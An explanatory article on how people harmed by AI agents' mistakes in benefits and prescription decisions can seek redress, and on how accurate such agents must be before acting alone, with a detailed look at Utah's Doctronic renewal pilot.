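Suppose an agent wrongly stops the office cleaner's rent support of €150 a week for six weeks. She borrows to pay her landlord and incurs €100 in interest and late fees. She also worries and sleeps badly, but never sees a doctor. The benefits office eventually pays her the missing €900. Whether she can also get compensation for the €100 or the anxiety depends on where she lives and what kind of mistake the agent made.

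### From notice to court review

A person needs notice of a decision before she can challenge it. The time limit for an appeal often runs from the date of the notice, so if an agent posts the notice to an online account, her time may run out before she reads it. In SNAP, the US food assistance program, a state must normally give ten days' notice before it cuts a household's benefits. If the household asks for a hearing in time, it can usually keep receiving those benefits until the decision, but it must repay the money if it loses.

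The notice also has to give reasons the cleaner can check. "Your earnings are too high" is little use to her. If the letter says the office used earnings of €1,000 a month from January to March, she can see at once that the figure is out of date.

An appeal body can look at the facts again. In Britain, a claimant first asks the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider, and can then go to an independent tribunal, which can hear new evidence and replace the decision with its own. But a tribunal decides one case at a time, so the department can comply with each ruling and keep making the same mistake in other cases, as the Australian government did during Robodebt.

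In a court review, the judge asks only whether the decision was lawful, but the ruling can help everyone the same rule affects. In *Johnson* (2020), four single mothers challenged the way Universal Credit's automated system counted their wages. The system added up earnings over monthly periods, so if a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, it could count two months' wages in one period and none in the next. The Court of Appeal in London held that the minister's refusal to fix this was irrational. To challenge an agent in the same way, claimants would have to find something common to all their cases, such as an instruction to treat an employer's silence as confirmation.

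### Hearings before the money stops

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as property and held that New York had to offer recipients a hearing before cutting them off. The state must tell recipients its reasons and let them dispute the evidence in person before an impartial official. The Court was mainly worried that someone wrongly cut off would have nothing to live on while she argued her case. A state would therefore probably violate the Constitution if it let an agent suspend subsistence payments before offering a hearing, however accurate the agent was. But *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same right.

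Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court decided that the government could stop disability benefits, which don't depend on financial need, without first holding a hearing. It weighed three things: how much the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

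Error rates therefore affect what procedure the law requires, but the judges had trouble using them because the rate depended on which decisions the parties counted. Their figures for the agency's reversal rate ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed at the later stage. The Court considered such figures relevant but rarely a satisfactory measure of fairness.

To see how the test might apply to an agent, suppose an office's agent suspends payments to 10,000 claimants a year, 200 of them wrongly. Phoning each claimant first would cost $8 a call, or $80,000 a year. If the calls caught three-quarters of the mistakes, 150 people would keep their money at a cost of about $530 each. No court would decide the case on this calculation alone, but an agency that had never measured its error rate would struggle to argue that the calls weren't worthwhile.

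Judges stopped the home-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas on different legal grounds. The Idaho court found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process. The Arkansas court found that the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting its formula. A state can fix a lack of notice by publishing its plans and adopting the formula again, without making it more accurate.

### Europe's restriction on automated decisions

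The EU regulates automated decisions more directly, through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a decision to stop their rent support clearly does.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need the third, because rent support isn't a contract and consent means little when someone could lose her home by refusing. German social law, for example, allows fully automated decisions if there is no reason for an official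 to handle the case, but the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out what a national law permitting fully automated decisions must contain. The authority must minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses health data, as many disability benefit decisions do.

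The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA wouldn't reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the credit agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender usually couldn't explain it.

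By the same reasoning, a contractor's system that rates claims for fraud could be making the decision if caseworkers almost always follow its rating, even though an official signs the letter. This extends a ruling about credit scores to public benefits, and a court might disagree. The cleaner's case is easier because her payment stopped before any official had looked at it.

A second ruling concerns explanations. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to know which of their personal data the assessor had used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be more useful to say how far different data would have changed the result. The cleaner's letter could say that her payments would have continued if her recorded earnings had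 been €600 a month instead of €1,000, which would help her spot the outdated figure.

The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so the agency should base it on logs rather than on an explanation the agent generates. A supplier can't block the explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. The agency must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

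The EU may soon relax Article 22 a little. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, national governments agreed their position on the wider package in October, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The change to the contract exception would make little difference to benefits decisions, which depend on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

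### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules don't apply to decisions made before then. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

The main restriction on automated decisions now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as health information, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. An agent could therefore decide a rent-support claim based only on earnings more freely than a disability claim that uses health data. For other significant automated decisions, the organisation must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

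A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Ministers may define "meaningful" further, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for this. An agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards might argue that a quick click by an official counted as meaningful involvement.

The new rules change less for benefits than they seem to. Since 1998, an act of Parliament has allowed a computer to make social security decisions as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. Claimants keep their right to go to the tribunal whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the cleaner could still get her €900 back.

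### Can an office blame its agent?

A person can get compensation only if somebody is legally responsible for the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline tried to avoid that responsibility. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

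Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

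Moffatt v. Air Canada is good evidence that courts will reject the excuse that software is responsible for its own errors, but it doesn't show that a government would have to pay. Air Canada is a private company, and the tribunal found that it owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. A benefits office and a claimant have no such relationship. The decision is also from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts don't have to follow it.

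In *Pintarich* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him off some of the interest he owed if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then claimed the interest anyway. The Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. If other courts took this view, an agent's promise might not bind anyone, even if a claimant had relied on it, although an agent's refusal would still stop her money.

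### Suing the state

Governments have often limited the claims people can bring against them. In the US, the Constitution protects states from many lawsuits in federal court. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois had been slow to process applications for aid from elderly, blind and disabled people. The Supreme Court ruled that a federal court could order the state to follow the rules in future, but not to pay the benefits it had wrongly withheld.

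Federal agencies have similar protection. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), which is close to the cleaner's case, several people had lost their disability benefits, won them back and received the missing payments. They then sued the officials responsible, seeking damages for their distress and for the food and shelter they had gone without. The Supreme Court recognised that late payment couldn't make up for what they had suffered, but it refused to let them claim damages because Congress had set up an appeals system that didn't provide for them.

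Michigan's highest court took a more generous approach in 2022, allowing victims of MiDAS, the state's faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud, to claim damages under the state constitution. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement. Other states' courts may read their constitutions differently.

English courts also tend to treat an appeal as a substitute for compensation. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988), a man who had won his unemployment benefit on appeal sued over the original refusal. The Court of Appeal held that the official who decided his claim owed him no duty of care, partly because Parliament had given him a right to appeal. He could have sued if the official had deliberately abused their power, but an agent's unintended error would not support such a claim.

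Germany allows claims for purely financial loss when an official breaches a duty owed to the claimant. The claimant normally has to show that the official was at fault. An agent can't be at fault in this sense, so she would probably have to show that whoever configured or supervised it was. She can also lose her claim by carelessly failing to appeal. A claimant who doesn't understand the notice of a decision may therefore lose both the appeal and the compensation.

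The arguments for protecting the state have some merit, because damages come from the same public budget as benefits, and officials who fear lawsuits may become slow and defensive. But these arguments were easier to accept when each mistake was made by one official. An agency keeps the money it saves by letting an agent act alone, while immunity leaves claimants to bear some of the losses from the agent's mistakes.

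### Anxiety as a data protection claim

The cleaner's best chance of compensation for her anxiety is under European data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for both material and non-material damage, including from public bodies. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a claimant must prove a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court accepted that fear of future misuse of personal data can count as damage, so a claimant doesn't need a diagnosis.

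The cleaner's difficulty is proving a breach. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If the agent relied on last quarter's earnings, she has a good argument that the agency broke this rule. She could also argue that no national law authorised the agent to decide alone.

Suppose instead that the agent had the right earnings but misread the rules on part-time work. If the agency had legal authority to automate the decision and offered the required safeguards, it might not have breached the GDPR. The cleaner might then get no compensation for the same lost money and sleep.

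Awards for mild distress are usually small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for people who had lost control of their data in a Facebook leak. British data protection law also covers distress. But the US Supreme Court decided in 2012 that people can't claim for mental distress under the federal Privacy Act, in a case where one agency had revealed a man's HIV status to another.

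### Defective software

The EU's new rules on defective products cover AI software but exclude most of the harm a benefits agent causes. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected this in May from "after 9 December".) Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its maker can be liable without being at fault.

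Some of the rules would suit a case about an AI agent well. A claimant with a plausible case can make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it is excessively difficult. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. The maker of Matthias's elevator would probably be liable under this rule if the elevator had injured somebody.

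The cleaner's claim would fail because the directive does not cover that kind of harm. It covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability.

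If she were diagnosed with a recognised anxiety disorder caused by the suspension, she could claim for treatment and for wages she lost through illness. The directive would still not cover her €100 in interest and fees, because those costs came from the missing rent money, not the illness. She also could not easily claim that the agent had corrupted her data by entering the wrong earnings, since the agency uses that record professionally.

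She might also have trouble showing that the agent was defective. The test is whether a product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and an agent that misreads payslips may pass that test even if it is useless for its job.

The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal the European Commission made in 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have created a presumption of causality that defendants could rebut, and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In May 2025, Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October because it foresaw no agreement. The Commission has left open whether to propose a revised version or try another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission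 Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Withdrawing the proposal was probably a smaller setback for the cleaner than for people injured by AI. The proposal would have made claims easier to prove, but each country would still have decided which losses could be compensated.

### When a health agent makes the mistake

Patients harmed by an agent that renews prescriptions could claim under the product directive if they were physically injured. They could also sue for medical negligence, which generally requires showing that a clinician or hospital owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable professional standard, and so caused their injury.

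*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) points out that negligence law usually assumes an identifiable human decision-maker. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but an agent isn't an employee. If no doctor saw the prescription, the patient might have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. This is one reason it matters who insures a pilot like Utah's.

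Many health workers don't know the rules either. Popa and colleagues tested 109 people at a Romanian university and its associated hospitals and clinics, including managers, lawyers and computer staff. The average score on liability for AI errors was 11.6 out of 20. Patients can hardly bring a claim over an error if nobody tells them about it, and people who scored higher were more confident about telling them. The study can't show that knowledge caused the confidence.

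Negligence law also provides little remedy for non-physical harm. In England, a patient generally can't claim for anxiety unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. A woman who relapsed because an agent wrongly refused to renew her antidepressants could have a claim, but she probably wouldn't if she noticed the refusal in time and spent two frightened days on the phone to get them.

### What the cleaner would recover

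The table shows what each route could do for the cleaner. Medical negligence doesn't apply to her.

| Route | Missing €900 | €100 in interest and fees | Anxiety without a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Suing the state | Usually left to the appeal | In some countries, often with proof of fault | Seldom |
| Data protection claim in the EU | Usually left to the appeal | If a breach caused it | If a breach caused it and she can prove it |
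| Product liability in the EU | No | No | No |
| Ombudsman | Can recommend payment | Can recommend payment | Can recommend payment |

A person with a good claim may still lose money by bringing it. Suppose a court would award a claimant €400, she has a 60% chance of winning, and a lawyer costs €1,500. On average she would recover €240, far less than the lawyer's bill, and in many countries she might also have to pay the other side's costs if she lost. Moffatt avoided this problem by using a tribunal that decides small claims in writing and doesn't require a lawyer. Winning C$650.88 in damages still took about fifteen months from the first refund request.

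### Group claims

People with the same complaint can share the cost. If 10,000 claimants brought the case together for €1 million, each would pay €100 for an average return of €240. A lawyer might then take the case for a share of the damages. The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to claim on their behalf, and the new product directive also allows claims on behalf of several injured people.

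Group claims are difficult because the members must have enough in common. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner tried to claim for about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, without asking each of them to join. Britain's Supreme Court blocked the claim because he hadn't shown what damage each person had suffered. Anxiety also differs from person to person, so a group claim for it faces the same problem.

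Robodebt's victims were easier to group into one claim because one unlawful calculation had produced their debts. An agent can make mistakes for different reasons in different files, which gives the agency's lawyers an argument for treating every case separately. Claimants would do better to challenge an agency decision that affected all of them, such as letting the agent stop payments without notice.

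### Ombudsmen and automatic payments

An ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, can help where a court can't. Complaining is free, and the complainant doesn't need to fit her loss into a legal category. The ombudsman can recommend that an office repay the cleaner's €100, apologise, compensate her for the worry, and look for others in the same position. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can also choose to compensate people for its own mistakes under a discretionary scheme.

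But many ombudsmen depend on governments to follow their recommendations. In 2024 Britain's parliamentary ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to tell women that their state pension age was rising, and recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950. The government accepted that it had been slow, but rejected the payments that December.

Under an automatic scheme, people would not have to claim compensation. British broadband companies that have joined such a scheme pay customers a fixed amount for each day that a repair is late. A benefits office could do the same for wrongly stopped payments. At €5 a day, the cleaner would receive €210 for her six weeks, which would cover her fees and leave some compensation for the worry.

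A daily payment would also make the agency bear some of the cost of long delays. The agent that wrongly delays 4,900 payments by two days each would cost the agency €49,000, while the one that stops 200 payments for ninety days would cost it €90,000.

Under a flat payment scheme, someone who lost her home would get the same €5 a day as everyone else, so she would need the right to claim more. The Dutch government's long queue of parents with larger losses shows how slowly such claims can move. An office that pays only for mistakes it admits also has a reason to admit fewer. To reach people who never complained, an independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of stopped payments, much as reviewers do for SNAP, and then search the remaining files for the same errors.

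## How accurate must an agent be before it may act alone?

Compensation comes after an agent's mistakes, but an office has to decide before launch whether the agent is accurate enough for its actions to take effect before anyone reviews them. It could require the agent to make no errors, match the accuracy of the people who do the job now, exceed it, or cause the least total harm. It could also set a separate limit for each kind of error, depending on how serious the error is and how easy it is to undo.

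### Five standards

Many of the Swedish women whom Viberg Johansson and colleagues interviewed expected medical technology to make no errors. Applying that standard to a whole service would in effect ban agents and keep the errors that officials make. Requiring zero errors is more reasonable for a few narrow errors that a fixed rule can block. For example, a prescription agent should never renew a drug for someone who has just reported a dangerous reaction to it.

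Anyone who requires an agent to perform as well as humans has to choose which humans to compare it with. Utah faced this choice with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Critics wanted the AI to see each patient's full medical record first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that many human prescribers don't see one either. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records. Requiring the full record would therefore hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. Utah's medical board instead compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient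 at every refill, a standard the AI could fall well short of even if it matched a doctor who approves renewals with little review.

Requiring an agent to be better than humans leaves a margin for measurement error and for mistakes that the agent repeats in every similar case. It also suits public opinion, because Bansak and Paulson found that people on average prefer a human to an algorithm that performs equally well. But the requirement can delay the use of an agent that already makes fewer mistakes than officials do. If officials wrongly refuse payments to 500 people a month and an agent would wrongly refuse 400, then 100 more people are wrongly refused in every month spent waiting for a more accurate agent.

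None of these standards accounts for speed. An office that instead chooses the option with the least expected harm, including the harm of waiting, can end up favoring an agent that makes more errors than officials do.

When limits are based on the severity and reversibility of errors, a good average can't compensate for breaking one of them. An office might let an agent get 2% of address changes wrong, allow far fewer errors in stopping payments, and never let it start an eviction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies a rule of this kind. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it demands more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and a strict limit can keep out an agent that would do less harm than the officials it would replace.

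### Trading errors for time

Suppose 100,000 people who are entitled to rent support apply for it. Officials take four weeks and wrongly refuse 5% of them. An agent decides at once but wrongly refuses 6%.

| | Officials | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials | 5,000 | 6,000 | +1,000 |
| Weeks spent waiting for a decision | 400,000 | 0 | −400,000 |

Human parity would rule the agent out. On expected cost, the agent saves 400 weeks of waiting for each extra false denial, so it does less harm only if a false denial costs less than 400 weeks of waiting. In general, the agent wins if

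cost of a false denial ÷ cost of a week's wait < weeks saved per claim ÷ extra error rate = 4 ÷ 0.01 = 400.

The number of claims doesn't matter. If the agent refused 8% of claims instead of 6%, the limit would drop to 133 weeks. If officials took one week instead of four, it would drop to 100 weeks.

Suppose the office corrects 70% of false denials after 20 weeks on average, and the other 30% of people wrongly denied go without support for two years. A false denial then means an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 104, or about 45 weeks, without support. On that estimate, the agent is the better choice by a wide margin. It is also the better choice if we use the trade-off between errors and speed that Dong and colleagues' American respondents accepted. Their answers imply that a false denial is as bad as about 42 weeks of waiting, or about 130 weeks on the stricter reading.

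However, this calculation treats every week without money as equally bad, and the twentieth week in a row is surely worse than the first. Some people will lose their homes. If one in ten of those wrongly refused did, the calculation would still favor the agent unless losing a home was worse than about 3,500 separate weeks of waiting. Many people would say it is, so the result depends on how often a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction. The office would need to find that out before relying on the calculation.

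### When the average misleads

A legal right can overturn the result. If the agent stopped existing payments instead of deciding new claims, a US state would have to offer recipients of subsistence benefits a hearing first, however many weeks the agent saved other people. In the EU, an agency would need a law authorising the automated decision.

Errors can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 claimants have irregular earnings. The agent wrongly refuses 33% of them but only 3% of everyone else, which still makes 6,000 false denials in total. Officials wrongly refuse 5% of both groups.

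| | Irregular earnings | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| False denials by officials | 500 | 4,500 |
| False denials by the agent | 3,300 | 2,700 |
| Weeks of waiting saved by the agent | 40,000 | 360,000 |

For most claimants the agent is both faster and more accurate. For people with irregular earnings, it saves 40,000 weeks of waiting but makes 2,800 extra false denials, so it is worthwhile only if a false denial does less harm than about 14 weeks of waiting. If each false denial counts as 45 weeks, the agent clearly isn't worthwhile for this group. The office could send these claims to officials and let the agent decide the rest, but only if it had measured the groups separately. False denials would then fall to 3,200, fewer than either the officials or the agent would make alone, and the office would keep 90% of the time saved.

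Repeated errors can make each false denial last longer, because someone whom the agent wrongly refuses may get the same answer every time she applies. Suppose an official's false denial lasts 20 weeks on average. The agent then wins only if its own false denials last less than about 83 weeks:

(400,000 + 5,000 × 20) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 83.

An office could stay below that if people could quickly appeal to a human, but it might not if appeals went back to the same agent.

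### Approving alone but never refusing alone

The office can also let the agent approve claims by itself and pass the rest to officials. In the original example, the agent would immediately approve 94,000 claims and pass on the 6,000 it would have refused. If the officials' mistakes were independent of the agent's, they would wrongly refuse 5% of the 6,000, so false denials would fall from 5,000 to 300. At worst, the 6,000 would include every claimant whom officials would have refused, and false denials would stay at 5,000. Either way, the office would save 376,000 of the 400,000 weeks.

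Approve-only authority also leads to more false awards. Suppose another 2,000 applicants aren't entitled to support, and that the agent and the officials would each wrongly approve 10% of them. The agent approves 200, and officials then approve about 180 of the 1,800 it passes on. The total of 380 is nearly double what officials alone would approve, because each improper claim has two chances to get through. Taxpayers might accept this in return for thousands fewer false denials, but an American state probably wouldn't for food assistance, because the 2025 law charges states for overpayments and not for wrongful refusals.

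An agent with no power to refuse can still keep people from their money by leaving a claim open for months. The office therefore needs a deadline after which any undecided claim goes to an official. The equivalent rule for existing payments is that the agent may continue them but only an official may stop them.

An agent should do alone only what an office can easily put right afterwards. This is a better general rule than letting it approve requests but not refuse them, which suits benefits because the worst errors there are refusals. In medicine, an approval can be dangerous, depending on the drug. A patient who waits two days for cholesterol tablets will usually be fine, but one who gets another 90 days of a blood thinner while bleeding internally may die.

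### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic was the first test of such a system in the United States. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months. Federal law doesn't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

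The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190 common medicines, such as those for blood pressure, depression and birth control. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI reads the photograph, checks it against a national database of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician. It can't refuse a renewal on clinical grounds, but if it can't match the name on the bottle to the patient, it turns her away with a technical support address. Someone who has recently changed her surname could therefore be refused without a physician seeing her case.

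The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal itself and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Under the original rule, Doctronic could have completed the first phase with hundreds of renewals for allergy tablets and hardly any for blood thinners. The state later tightened that phase. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 reviewed prescriptions before it can advance, and the policy office must approve the move.

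In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) confirmed that a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on Politico, had described an AI that renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", though it also mentioned that doctors were checking the first 250 prescriptions in each class. The early reports described what the AI would be allowed to do in later phases as if it were already doing it. The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so its results up to then come from an AI that recommends renewals rather than an agent acting alone.

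That confirmation was a reply to a letter in which 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of the pilot only after it launched, and that patients who keep refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because physicians were checking every case, but it has since set up a working group with the board.

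In May, the policy office also considered the critics' demand for full medical records. It decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and should ask those who decline why. A strict requirement would have shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. The office argued that missed medication also kills people, which is an argument from expected harm. For riskier drugs it relied on severity instead, and proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. The state has removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the list.

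Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But its terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since a renewal costs $4, nearly everyone's cap would have been $200. The policy office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now requires every company in the program to have insurance that covers AI errors or to insure itself. Insurance helps a patient only if the company is liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company like Doctronic is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

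The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. To continue, it needs a 12-month extension from the policy office, which can grant up to two. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) reported in November that the state had kept the program, although this may refer to the state's answer to the medical board rather than to an extension. Either way, Utah is expanding the approach. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October on further trials in prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

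### Is wanting more information an error?

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that means about 65 recommended renewals that physicians did not agree with and about 87 escalations that they did not judge appropriate.

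| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 87 unnecessary escalations took up some patients' time and gave some physicians extra work, but they are not false denials, because a physician could still renew the prescription. The policy office welcomes this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the AI to approve more.

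The 65 disputed renewals matter more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physician in these cases wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed them and usually agreed with the AI. If a renewal counts as correct when at least one of the two physicians supported it, the AI was right 97% of the time.

That figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 undisputed ones, they would probably have objected to some. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a more useful comparison. Reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is evidence that the AI judged the information it had collected about as well as the reviewers did, but it doesn't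 show that the information was complete. If a patient didn't mention her new kidney disease, the AI and both physicians could all wrongly approve the drug.

Whether the 65 cases are errors depends on the reference standard. A renewal is a procedural error if a careful physician would have asked for the test results first, but it is an outcome error only if the drug was no longer suitable, and most of the missing results may well have been normal. An agent acting alone should have to meet the procedural standard, because the missing test would have revealed the danger, and perhaps nobody will ask for it after the agent has sent the prescription. These errors should still be counted separately from renewals that harmed someone. Doctronic could find out how much they matter by obtaining the missing results. If two of the 65 showed that the patient should stop the drug, about 0.3% of recommended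 renewals would have been unsafe for that reason.

The early signs are fairly reassuring. At about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. But the sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked with the company. The state has started an independent evaluation. Doctronic's best-known figure is less relevant because it comes from urgent-care visits, not renewals. In a study the company cited in its application, the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases, but Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

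### What a test can prove

Even a perfect result in the first phase would leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a convenient approximation known as the rule of three:

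highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that made no errors in 250 prescription renewals could still get about one in 83 wrong. That might be tolerable for allergy tablets but not for blood thinners. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 cases without an error. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only about a 22% chance of passing that test. A fairer test would be larger and allow a few errors.

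Showing that an agent is more accurate than officials is harder still, because the office has to measure both. To reliably tell a 5% error rate from a 6% one, reviewers would need to re-examine about 8,000 claims decided by officials and 8,000 decided by the agent. With only 250 of each, the office couldn't tell which was more accurate.

These calculations assume that each case is independent. Doctronic's agreement counts patients, but the state's revised rule counts prescriptions, and the company says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's medical history, it may make the same mistake in every renewal, so three correct renewals for one patient are little more evidence of accuracy than one. A sample of 250 prescriptions for 120 people is therefore weaker evidence than 250 for 250 different people.

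The agent must also stay the same. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more renewals, the earlier reviews no longer apply. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved tool without the same scrutiny. An office could repeat part of the test after each significant change, starting with the cases the change was meant to affect.

### The accuracy regulators have accepted

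Regulators have already let some AI systems make a diagnosis alone. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. The company had agreed before the trial that the system must detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the rest (its specificity). In the trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

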